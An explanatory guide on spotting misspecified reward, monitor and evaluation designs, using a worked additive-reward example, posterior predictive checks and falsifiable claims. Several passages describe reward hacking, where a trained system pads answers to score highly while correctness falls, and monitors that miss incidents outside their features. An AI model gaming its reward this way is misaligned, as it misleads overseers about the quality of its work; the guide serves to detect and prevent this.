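# How to detect wrong structural assumptions behind good scores

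## What a structural assumption is, and why a good score does not test it

A structural assumption is a choice about which parts a model divides a task into and how those parts combine. People who build AI systems make these choices by hand, usually early on. For instance, a designer may decide that the reward for an answer (the number that training pushes up) is a weighted sum of a mark for correctness and a mark for completeness. The parameters are the numbers fitted to this form afterwards, such as how much correctness counts relative to completeness.

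An assumed structure can differ from the real task in ways that no choice of parameters can fix. This difference is called misfit, or misspecification in statistics. It is easy to overlook because people usually judge a system by a headline metric, a single score such as accuracy, average reward or a benchmark total, and that score can stay high while the structure is wrong.

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, separated specification, the choice of a model's mathematical form or structure, from estimation, the calculation of its parameters from a sample. Spanos (2006), in *Where do statistical models come from?*, describes how choosing a form reduces the statistician's original uncertainty to uncertainty about the parameters. If the chosen form is a weighted sum, fitting can produce better or worse weights, but it cannot show that a sum was the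 wrong form. Fisher left the choice of form to experience and added that its adequacy "may be tested a posteriori", which is a separate step from fitting.

Three kinds of design show what counts as structure:

- A reward that is a weighted sum of criteria. The list of criteria and the plus signs between them are structure, and the weights are parameters. The plus signs bring in compensation: a gain on one criterion can make up for a failure on another.
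- A monitor that reads a fixed list of features, for example a program that watches an AI agent and raises an alarm on the basis of the commands it runs and the files it opens. The list rests on an assumption of sufficiency, namely that once these features are known, nothing else about the case helps to predict trouble. The weight of each feature and the alarm threshold are parameters.
- An evaluation that reports fixed categories. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, sort 544 questions that people find easy into 20 categories. They had started with five broad areas, found that these often mixed several skills in one question, and redrew the scheme as 23 narrower skills, three of which lost all their questions in quality control. Another team could reasonably have drawn the lines elsewhere.

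### A worked example

Suppose a question-answering system gives 1,000 answers, each either correct (A = 1) or incorrect (A = 0), and either complete (C = 1) or incomplete (C = 0). Ninety per cent are correct and ninety per cent are complete, independently of each other. So 810 answers are both, 90 are correct but incomplete, 90 are complete but incorrect, and 10 are neither. If an answer is worth something only when it is both correct and complete, its true quality is the product A × C, which is 1 for the 810 answers and 0 for the other 190.

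The designer does not know this and assumes a sum, R = w₀ + w₁A + w₂C. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the weights that make the average squared difference between R and true quality as small as possible. To find them, write A = 0.9 + a and C = 0.9 + c, where a and c are deviations from the averages. Multiplying out gives

A × C = 0.81 + 0.9a + 0.9c + ac.

The first three terms already form a sum of the permitted kind. The last term, ac, has no correlation with either A or C, because the two vary independently, so no choice of weights can absorb any of it. Without that term, and with a and c turned back into A and C, the best additive fit is

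R = −0.81 + 0.9A + 0.9C.

| Group | Answers | True quality | Additive fit | Fit minus truth | Share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 810 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1% |
| Correct, incomplete | 90 | 0 | 0.09 | +0.09 | 9% |
| Incorrect, complete | 90 | 0 | 0.09 | +0.09 | 9% |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 81% |

This is an excellent fit by the usual measures. The variance of true quality is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.1539, and the variance of the leftover term is 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081, so the sum explains 94.7% of the variance. If the designer only wants to separate good answers from bad ones, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies all 1,000 correctly.

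Now suppose C measures coverage, where 1 means the answer covers everything the question asks for, and the system learns to pad its answers until C = 2. An incorrect padded answer is worth 0, but it scores −0.81 + 0 + 1.8 = 0.99, the same as a correct and complete answer.

### Why optimisation ends up where the fit fails

Over the original 1,000 answers, the fit scores some too high and others too low, and its average error is zero. But training changes the answers in whatever direction raises R, rather than drawing them at random from that collection. Under the fitted sum, an extra unit of coverage adds 0.9 whether or not the answer is correct, while under the true product it adds nothing when the answer is incorrect. For incorrect answers, the fit therefore exceeds the truth by −0.81 + 0.9C. This error is a harmless 0.09 at C = 1, but it rises to 0.99 at C = 2 and 1.89 at C = 3, and it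 grows without limit as C increases.

Making an answer correct also raises the reward by 0.9, but padding is usually easier, so the easiest way to get a higher reward is usually to produce answers in the region where the fit is worst. The same thing happens with any imperfect score. A score is true quality plus an error, and selecting for a high score selects for both. When quality is hard to raise, most of the gain comes from the error.

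This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from what it was meant to stand for. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a close counterpart of the example in a model trained to give medical answers against a weighted list of criteria. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 and factual correctness fell by 0.85.

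### Fitting picks the best member of the wrong family

A fitting procedure still produces estimates when the true form is not among the options. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes what happens with maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If no model in the family matches the truth, the estimates converge, under suitable conditions, to the "pseudo-true" parameters. These are the parameters of the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Least squares behaves the same way, with squared error as the distance.

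The fitted weights can then look meaningful without describing anything in the task. In the example, the weight of 0.9 on correctness is just the share of answers that are complete. If that share changes, so does the weight, even though the value of a correct answer stays the same. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that, in general, the slopes of the best linear fit depend on the mix of cases if and only if the true relation is not linear.

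They also point out that a wrong form looks nearly right when the cases span a narrow range. In the example, the wrong structure fits better as the system's performance improves. If a share p of the answers is correct and the same share is complete, the best sum explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance, which is 67% when p is one half, 94.7% at 0.9 and 99.5% at 0.99.

The size of the unexplained remainder doesn't reveal a wrong assumption either. Buja and colleagues split what a linear fit leaves over into noise, which is random scatter around the true relation, and nonlinearity, which is misfit. The example has no noise, so the missing 5.3% is all misfit, but a designer who saw only the total would probably blame noisy labels. A model with the right form can easily score lower than one with the wrong form if its data are much noisier. Spanos (2011), in *Foundational Issues in Statistical Modeling*,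 accordingly holds that good fit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's assumptions to be valid.

### Averages hide rare cases

Ten answers in a thousand account for 81% of the squared error in the table, yet the total is still 94.7%. In medicine, the rare cases can matter most. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that is used to detect collapsed lungs, among other conditions, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance of ranking a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87.

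A radiologist who reviewed the missed cases noticed that many of the patients had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so these patients were untreated and their lives may have been in danger. When the team scored the two groups separately, the model reached 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Eighty per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. The model also seems to have relied on the drain, which predicts the label well on average but is useless for finding new cases.

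Language models give a milder version of the problem. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and on average these models answered all four variants correctly on four tries each in 85.8% of families. If every try failed independently 3% of the time, only about 61% of families would have all sixteen tries correct, so the failures must cluster in particular questions. A single-try score of 97% is compatible with either independent or clustered failures, and anyone relying on the model needs to know which pattern holds. Public rankings seldom help, because they rarely break results down by subgroup, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

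### The score often uses the structure under test

Suppose training turns all 1,000 answers into incorrect, padded ones. Average reward rises from 0.81 to 0.99, while average true quality falls from 0.81 to 0. A team whose headline metric is average reward will record an improvement, because it is measuring the result with the same sum that caused the drop in quality.

Circularity can be harder to see in a monitor. A team may test its monitor on past incidents that it found using the same features the monitor checks. Incidents that left no trace in those features are missing from the test set, so the detection rate looks excellent. Similarly, if an evaluation has twenty categories, a failure that fits none of them cannot lower the total score.

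An outside reference avoids this circularity. It is a judgement or measurement of the same cases made without using the structure under test. In the example, an expert could read each answer and decide whether to rely on it, without adding up marks for correctness and coverage. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three AI models compare answers from before and after training, once with the list of criteria and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. An outside reference can also be wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these judges could share blind spots. Still, a reversal of that size is hard to explain unless the criteria left out something important.

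### Misfit, too little data and changed cases

A poor result on new cases can come from having too few examples as well as from misfit. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) separates these problems into estimation uncertainty and model uncertainty, and only estimation uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. In the example, the weights would vary noticeably between samples of 50 answers. They would be very close to −0.81, 0.9 and 0.9 with a million answers, but an answer that is neither correct nor complete would still score −0.81 instead of 0.

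The cases met in use can also change. In one common form of this, which statisticians call covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Suppose harder questions arrive, and now only half the answers are correct and half are complete. A designer who fitted a multiple of A × C would find a multiplier of 1 both before and after the change. The old additive fit explained 94.7% of the variance before the change but explains only about 10% after it. Even a sum refitted to the new cases explains only 67%.

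*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems where the model's form is right, ordinary fitting on the old cases alone finds the best predictor for the new ones. When the form is wrong, the best fit to the old cases can differ drastically from the best fit to the new, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains. In *Bayesian workflow* (2020), Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues mention a practical example, a linear model that fits well at first and breaks down when data from new conditions come in. People then blame the new conditions, although the model's form was wrong from the start.

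*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a fitted quantity as well specified if it stays the same whatever the mix of inputs, apart from mixes that make fitting impossible. It adds that in practice there are only degrees of misspecification, so a useful check shows how large a misfit is and where it lies.

### How likely a check is to notice

The power of a check is the probability that it detects a misfit of a given kind and size. Suppose the designer of the additive reward checks it on 50 fresh answers. Only one answer in a hundred is neither correct nor complete, so about 60% of such samples contain no answer of this kind. In those samples, the sum −1 + A + C equals the true quality of every answer, so no analysis of them could reveal that the structure is wrong. The power of the check is therefore at most about 40%. The designer would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of including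 at least one that is neither correct nor complete.

The mistake that tends to follow is to treat a lack of evidence against a hypothesis as evidence for it, when the test had little power to find any. Spanos lists this among the standard fallacies of testing. It can also occur with more elaborate methods, including posterior predictive checks, which compare real data with data simulated from the fitted model. A random sample of the original answers, however large, has no power to detect the failure on padded answers, because none of the originals has C = 2. The designer will learn of that failure only by writing padded answers on purpose or by waiting for training to produce them.

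## Turning a design into claims that data can contradict

The first step in checking a design is to list each claim it depends on. Gelman and colleagues describe a statistical model as a set of modules, many of them placeholders that the analyst can replace when necessary. For example, the analyst can replace a straight line with a curve and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If each module has its own claim, a failed check points to the module that needs replacing.

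Data could contradict a useful claim. For example, a few dozen expert grades could disprove the claim that answers with the same marks for correctness and coverage get the same expert grade on average. A claim like "the reward captures quality" is less useful because it is compatible with almost any data.

Most rewards, monitors and evaluations rely on several of the five assumptions below. X stands for the features or marks the design uses, and Y stands for an outside reference, such as an expert's overall grade.

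### The chosen features are sufficient

Statisticians write sufficiency as Y ⊥ V | X, which means that, given X, no other fact V about the case helps to predict Y. A single V that does help contradicts this. For example, if experts give lower grades to answers that cite invented sources, even among answers with full marks for correctness and coverage, then those two marks are not sufficient.

Nobody can list every possible V, but people who work on such cases often know many of them without being able to write them down. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, therefore use an expert's judgement as V. Their test needs the features, the eventual outcome and the expert's judgement for each case:

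1. Pair up cases whose features are identical, or nearly so.
2. Measure how far the expert's judgements are from the outcomes.
3. In each pair, swap the two judgements with probability one half and measure again. Repeat this many times.
4. If the real judgements do better than nearly all the swapped versions, the expert knew something that the features leave out.

Only pairs in which both the judgements and the outcomes differ are informative. An expert who was guessing would get five out of five such pairs right one time in 32, so a small study can be enough if the expert's extra knowledge is strong. Using pairs that are only nearly identical requires assuming that experts treat nearly identical cases alike.

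Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians who decided whom to admit, yet the test gave strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained information missing from the score. Experts' decisions can therefore reveal that a model lacks a feature, even when the experts predict less accurately than the model.

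*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies the same condition to college advisers and their students' later results. It treats dependence as necessary for expertise, but not as proof of it. One reason for caution is that advice can change a student's results even if the adviser made poor choices about which students to advise.

The size of a violation matters as well as its existence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) measures it for cases where Y and V are both yes-or-no. For each value of X, let p be the share of cases that have V, and let d be the difference in the rate of Y between cases with V and cases without it. The measure is the average of p(1 − p)|d| over all values of X, and it is zero only if V adds no information about Y beyond X. If half the answers with full marks cite invented sources, and experts accept 75% of these and 95% of the others, the value for this group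 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05.

### The parts add up, and one can make up for another

An additive design assumes that the average of Y is w₀ + w₁A + w₂C. With yes-or-no marks, this means that making an answer correct raises its average grade by the same amount whether or not the answer is complete. In the question-answering example, correctness raises the grade by 1 among complete answers and by 0 among incomplete ones, which contradicts the additive assumption.

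The comparison requires overall grades for all four combinations of the two marks, in roughly equal numbers. If grades on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.3 within each combination, 36 answers per combination give the comparison a standard error of 0.1. A random sample would need about 3,600 answers to include 36 that are neither correct nor complete, so the designer should pick answers by their marks.

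Some experts will only rank answers, and the gap between two ranks has no fixed size. Ranks still allow a weaker check. If the ranking comes from a sum with positive weights, a correction that moves a complete answer up must also move an incomplete one up.

The claim that more coverage can compensate for lower accuracy needs to be listed separately from the claim that the score is a sum. Compensation can occur even when the score isn't a sum. With graded marks, for example, if the score is accuracy times coverage, twice the coverage makes up for half the accuracy. The compensation claim is false if experts reject incorrect answers however much they cover, and testing it requires padded answers written for that purpose.

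### The categories cover everything and do not overlap

The claim here is that every case belongs to exactly one category. A failure that fits no category, or fits two, contradicts it. For example, an answer about a medicine that leaves out the warning for children is incomplete and, for a parent, also incorrect. A reward that treats these as separate faults subtracts 0.9 twice for one mistake.

If annotators must choose exactly one category, they cannot report that a failure fits none of them or several. The form needs options for "none of these" and "more than one", and the failures should be collected without using the categories, for example from users' complaints. Another approach is to have people sort failures into groups without seeing the official list. Even if 100 randomly drawn failures all fit the categories, the share of failures that do not fit could still be as high as 3%.

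### One scale ranks everything

A reward gives each response a single number, so using one assumes that a single scale can represent people's preferences. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. The model holds exactly when every response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of people preferring one response to another equal the ratio of the first response's number to the second's (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

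The odds must therefore multiply across pairs. If people prefer answer P to Q 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If they also prefer Q to R 75% of the time, the odds of P over R must be 9 to 1, or 90%. A measured rate of 60% would contradict the model. Checking this takes repeated comparisons of all three pairs, but many datasets contain each pair only once.

### The relation is the same in every group and period

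Formally, this is sufficiency with the group or the date as V, which means that among cases with the same X, the average of Y should not depend on V. For example, it would be contradicted if experts accepted correct but incomplete answers to travel questions but rejected them for medical ones. To check this, the designer needs overall grades with the topic and date recorded, and enough cases with the same marks in each group.

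Comparing fitted weights between groups is not a substitute, because when a model has the wrong form, its weights change with the mix of cases even if the relation is the same in every group.

The people who supply the judgements can differ too. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected the most sensitive person's choices six times as much as the least sensitive person's.

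### Finding an outside reference

Every claim above depends on Y. A reference is fit for a check only if the failure in question would change it.

Blind overall grades are usually the quickest to get. Experts see the question and the answer, but not the marks, the criteria or the reward, and answer one practical question, such as whether they would act on the advice. Two experts should grade some answers independently, because their disagreement shows how much variation to expect even when the structure is right. The main danger is that experts will rush. Xing notes that people with little time attend to what is easy to check, such as fluency, length and confidence, so hurried graders may give padded answers high grades, just as the reward does. Planting errors in some answers is a way to measure how much graders miss. If they notice only 6 of 20 planted errors, their grades will seldom contradict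 a reward that ignores such errors.

Later outcomes, such as whether code ran, whether a user had to ask again or whether a patient came back, arrive slowly and are often stand-ins for what the designer cares about. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes an admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School that learned from earlier admissions decisions and screened out women and racial minorities. Testing it against those decisions would have made it look accurate. A stand-in can also fail for only some groups. For example, a healthcare algorithm that used costs to represent medical need underestimated the needs of Black patients.

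Coston proposes a test for scores that may predict the wrong outcome. The designer names an outcome that the score should not predict, then compares how well the score predicts that outcome and the intended one. For the question-answering reward, the designer could compare how well it predicts expert acceptance with how well it predicts whether an answer is long. The score passes only if the data provide enough evidence that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the unwanted one. An invalid score is therefore unlikely to pass, but a valid score can fail for lack of data. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed when the unwanted outcome was gender but not when it was race.

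A third option is to use experts' own work on the same cases, such as diagnoses or written answers, which often already exists. The experts must have done this work before seeing the system's output, or they may have copied its mistakes.

### A check that could have failed

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, counts passing a check as evidence for a claim only if the data agree with the claim and the check would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. A check that meets the second condition is severe.

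Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, describes the opposite, a check that could hardly fail. Researchers at Duke University claimed that their model could predict which chemotherapy would help a patient, and more than 100 people signed up for trials based on it. According to a student who raised the alarm, the researchers had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

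Severity, like power, depends on the size of the flaw. Suppose the designer commissions 20 incorrect, padded answers to test compensation, and careful experts accept all of them. If compensation failed for a quarter of such answers, the chance of this result would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so the check is severe against a flaw that large. If it failed for one answer in twenty, the chance would be 36%, so the result is only weak evidence against a flaw that small.

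Beating a rival model is weaker evidence than it looks. Mayo gives the example of a single white swan, which refutes "all swans are black" but hardly establishes that 90% of swans are white. In the question-answering example, the sum explains twice as much of the variance in quality as correctness alone, but it is still wrong. The correct model, the product, was not included in the comparison.

The way a team collects data can also guarantee that a model passes a test of its assumptions. Pukdee and colleagues prove that comparisons always fit the Bradley–Terry model if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt come from two independent sources. Some teams produce data in roughly this way, using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. A good fit to such data is no evidence that a single scale can represent what people want.

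There is a mathematical limit on how severe a test of sufficiency can be. Shah and Peters, in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), show that without further assumptions about continuous features, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% in all cases where sufficiency holds will detect any given violation at most 5% of the time. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) explains that this happens because, for every violation, there is a case where sufficiency holds that the test can't distinguish from it. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that tests with a looser limit on false alarms can detect many violations, but each test still has some that it flags barely more often than it raises false alarms.

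This limit doesn't apply to features with only a few possible values, such as the marks for correctness and coverage, because the designer can compare cases with exactly the same marks. For continuous features, the practical approach is to name the omissions that would matter most and test for those.

### Assumptions that leave no trace

Two structures are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data of a given kind, so more data of that kind will never distinguish them. If the structures do predict different data, but the sample happens to lack the cases where their predictions differ, a larger sample can supply those cases.

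Xing found an equivalence of this sort in the human choices from which many reward models learn. The usual assumption is that the log odds of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 equal the difference in their quality. Xing replaces this with

log odds = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in quality that a person would see after full consideration, β is how much of it gets through the person's limited attention, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first or the more familiar-looking answer. Suppose 73% of people choose answer 1, which corresponds to log odds of about 1. There are at least three explanations:

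- Answer 1 is somewhat better and people notice (Δ = 1, β = 1, η = 0).
- Answer 1 is much better but people notice only part of the difference (Δ = 4, β = 0.25, η = 0).
- Answer 2 is better but habit favours answer 1 (Δ = −1, β = 1, η = 2).

Xing proves that for any assumed qualities and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Without defaults, the choices show which answer in a pair is better, but not by how much. An even split could mean that the answers are equally good or that one has a serious flaw nobody noticed.

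*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, has a similar problem. A reward is partially identifiable when behaviour rules out some possibilities but leaves more than one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards remain indistinguishable under the standard models of behaviour. Some are indistinguishable because they assign different rewards to an action's possible results but give the action the same average reward.

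For example, suppose an assistant can answer from memory, for a reward of 0.8, or search for a source, which succeeds half the time. One candidate reward gives 1 for every search. Another gives 2 for a successful search and 0 for a failed one. Both average 1 per search, so either explains why the assistant searches. If searches later succeed only one time in ten, searching still has the higher reward under the first candidate, but under the second its average falls to 0.2, below the reward for answering from memory.

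Skalse and Abate show that for two common models of nearly optimal behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because all the remaining candidate rewards rank the possible behaviours in the same order. If the environment changes even slightly, the inferred reward can be as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows.

If rival structures score equally well but predict different results in a new situation, data from that situation can distinguish them. In the search example, watching the assistant where searches usually fail would be enough. For human choices, the designer can show each pair of answers in both orders to expose a habit of picking the first, give some people more time or better information, and include pairs whose difference in quality is already known.

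Response times can also help. In the experiment with the bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Each choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while each response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still a small amount, and judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, but annotation platforms usually record these times already.

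### The claims behind the question-answering reward

| Commitment | Observation that would contradict it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and coverage are sufficient | Among answers with full marks, experts grade those with invented sources lower | Blind grades for answers with the same marks, and a check of their sources |
| The two marks add up | Correctness raises the grade of complete answers but not of incomplete ones | About 36 blind grades for each of the four combinations |
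| Coverage can make up for an error | Experts reject incorrect, padded answers that the reward puts at 0.99 | About 20 such answers, written on purpose |
| The two criteria cover every fault | Experts reject an answer with full marks and give a reason that fits neither criterion | Written reasons from experts who have not seen the criteria |
| The two criteria do not overlap | One omission costs an answer both marks | A stated reason for every lost mark, from two independent markers |
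| One scale ranks all answers | Experts prefer P to Q and Q to R 75% of the time, but P to R only 60% | Repeated comparisons of all three pairs |
| The relation is the same for all topics and dates | Answers with the same marks get different grades in medicine and travel, or in March and September | Blind grades with topic and date, for all four combinations in each group |
| Experts' choices reflect quality, not inattention or habit | None in the choices alone; preferences that change with more time or a reversed order | Both orders of each pair, varied time limits, pairs with a known difference, response times |

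## Simulating data from the assumed structure and comparing it with the real data

A posterior predictive check takes less preparation than testing the claims behind a design one at a time, which requires, for each claim, an observation that would contradict it. The designer fits the assumed structure, simulates new data from the fitted version, and looks for differences between the simulated and real data. If the structure is about right, the two should look alike.

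The check works without a rival model, but the assumed structure must be complete enough to generate data. A weighted sum of marks therefore needs an assumption about how grades scatter around the sum, usually that the noise is normally distributed.

### How the method developed

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes the parameter values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Combining it with the data gives the posterior distribution, which describes the values that remain plausible afterwards. The statistician George Box argued in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) that science needs both estimation, which fits a model, and criticism, which confronts the model with data. He split the model into a part for each task:

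p(y, θ | M) = p(θ | y, M) × p(y | M),

where y is the data, θ the parameters and M the assumptions. The first factor on the right is the posterior, which serves estimation. The second is the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every data set the assumptions could produce, and serves criticism.

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example in which the predictive distribution reveals a problem that the posterior does not. An analyst expects a success rate of about 0.2, with as much confidence as 20 earlier trials would justify, and then runs 10 new trials. Under these assumptions, the predictive distribution gives exactly three successes a probability of 17% and eight or more a probability of only 0.13%. Yet the posterior after eight successes looks unremarkable, with a rate of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

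Box's check simulates from the prior, so a failure may mean only that the prior was poor. If the prior is very vague, the simulated data sets vary so much that almost any real data set would pass. Guttman had suggested in 1967 that analysts simulate from the posterior instead. *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) gave this version its formal Bayesian definition.

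Blei (2011) explains in *Posterior Predictive Checks* that Rubin's version requires the analyst to decide what counts as repeating the study. For the question-answering reward, this could mean grading the same 1,000 answers again or collecting 1,000 new ones. Regrading the same answers is enough to check the relation between marks and grades. Simulating new answers would also require assumptions about how often answers are correct or complete.

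*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended the method to statistics that depend on the parameters as well as the data. The work grew out of a brain-imaging problem with 22,464 measurements, in which brightness could not be negative anywhere in the image. This restriction made the textbook test of fit invalid, but simulation could still show how large the errors should be if the model were correct.

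According to *Posterior predictive checking is for non-Bayesians too!* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, Bayesians and non-Bayesians were both hostile to these checks when he presented them around 1991. Analysts now use them for non-Bayesian models too, and a popular R package provides them.

### The procedure

1. Fit the assumed structure to the real data y, which gives a posterior distribution for the parameters θ.
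2. Draw one set of parameters from the posterior. For the additive reward, a draw might be w₀ = −0.82, w₁ = 0.91, w₂ = 0.90 and a noise standard deviation of 0.136.
3. Simulate a replicated data set, yʳᵉᵖ, from those parameters. Here, that means calculating −0.82 + 0.91A + 0.90C for each of the 1,000 answers and adding random noise to each result.
4. Calculate the discrepancy statistic T, such as the average grade of some group of answers, on both the replicated and the real data.
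5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, say 1,000 times, and plot the replicated values with the real value marked among them.

The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that the replicated value is at least as large as the real one:

p = Pr(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫ Pr(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

In practice, the p-value is the share of the 1,000 repetitions in which the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the real statistic is larger than the model can explain, and a value near 1 means that it is smaller. If the statistic also depends on the parameters, step 4 calculates it for both the real and the simulated data with the parameters from the current draw.

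An analyst who used ordinary least squares can draw the weights from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, using their standard errors and correlations. With 1,000 answers, this gives almost the same result as a Bayesian fit with a vague prior. The simulations usually take much less time than the fitting, and the analyst can reuse the same replicated data sets for any number of statistics.

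### The additive reward under the check

Suppose an expert grades each of the 1,000 answers, and each grade is the answer's true quality, A × C, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so grades can fall slightly below 0 or above 1. The designer fits a weighted sum plus normal noise.

The weights come out close to −0.81, 0.9 and 0.9, as before, but the fitted noise has a standard deviation of about 0.135. Only the noise term can absorb the misfit, so its fitted variance is the true noise variance of 0.01 plus the misfit's variance of 0.0081, and the square root of 0.0181 is about 0.135. The check gives the results below. For simplicity, the real values leave out the small effect of grading noise on each average.

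| Statistic | Real data | Simulated data, mean ± standard deviation | Distance in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all grades | 0.81 | 0.81 ± 0.006 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spread of all grades (standard deviation) | 0.405 | 0.405 ± 0.006 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the 900 correct answers | 0.90 | 0.90 ± 0.006 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the 810 correct and complete | 1 | 0.99 ± 0.007 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
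| Mean of the 90 correct but incomplete | 0 | 0.09 ± 0.020 | 4.6 | above 0.999 |
| Mean of the 10 neither correct nor complete | 0 | −0.81 ± 0.046 | 17 | below 0.001 |

The simulated mean of the last group has a standard deviation of 0.135 × √(1/10 + 0.019) = 0.046. The 1/10 comes from averaging ten noisy grades, and the 0.019 from uncertainty about the weights. The real mean is 0.81 higher than the simulated one, or about 17 standard deviations. A designer who checked only the first three statistics would conclude that the model fits perfectly.

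### Choosing the statistic

The first three statistics had to match the real data, whether or not the assumed structure is right. Least squares picks the weights so that the errors average zero over all answers, over the correct answers and over the complete answers, so the means of those groups match. The fitted noise makes the overall spread match too. In Mayo's terms, these checks are not severe tests.

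A useful statistic measures something that fitting the model did not already force to match between the simulated and real data. One good way to find such statistics is to group the data by something the model leaves out. The additive reward has no term for the combination of the two marks, and grouping the answers by combination exposes the misfit. The answers could also be grouped by topic, grader, month or answer length.

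With 40 topics, some gaps between real and simulated means will look large by chance. The designer can use the largest gap across all topics as a single statistic and compute it the same way for each simulated data set, so the p-value accounts for the number of topics.

Some statistics can reveal a problem even when the data aren't grouped in the right way. The lowest of the 1,000 real grades would be around −0.3, while the lowest simulated grade would usually be around −1.0. Grading some answers twice can also reveal a problem. If the fitted noise of 0.135 were all grading noise, two independent grades of the same answer would differ with a standard deviation of 0.19, but the actual figure is 0.14. With 100 randomly chosen answers graded twice, the gap between 0.19 and 0.14 is three to four standard errors, which shows that part of the supposed noise is misfit.

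Plots can show where a model fails when a single number would not. Gelman, Meng and Stern fitted a model to death rates for insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the rate rises with age at an increasing pace. Two statistics for overall fit gave p-values of 6% and 10%, which are not decisive. But a plot of the real rates against nine simulated sets showed that the misfit was mostly at the oldest ages. The observed rate fell from about 19 deaths per 1,000 at age 61 to 9 at age 63, although under the model it had to keep rising.

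### What happens when the data are used twice

The standard objection to posterior predictive checks is that they use the same data to fit and test the model. Fitting pulls the model towards the data, so the simulated data may resemble the real data even when the structure is wrong.

*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives a simple example in which an analyst assumes that the data follow a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean, and uses the sample average as the statistic. The data really come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces such extreme values that the sample average never converges. Because the fitted mean follows the sample average, the simulated averages centre on the real one. As the sample grows, the p-value approaches 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy.

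A p-value is calibrated if it is uniformly distributed when the model is right, so that it falls below 0.05 in 5% of cases. Posterior predictive p-values tend to bunch around 0.5 instead, so a threshold of 0.05 raises fewer false alarms than intended but also misses more real misfits. A p-value of 0.2 could be quite surprising under a correct model, and the analyst would not know.

The size of the effect depends on how closely the statistic follows the fitted parameters. The p-value is calibrated if the two are independent, but goes to 0.5 if they are perfectly correlated, whether or not the assumed structure is correct. Most statistics fall between these extremes, and it is often hard to tell where.

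Rescaling the p-values can fix the false-alarm rate without restoring the power. Moran and colleagues tried two published rescaling methods in the normal–Cauchy example. Both produced p-values that were uniformly distributed for normal and Cauchy data alike, so the rescaled check still could not detect the misfit.

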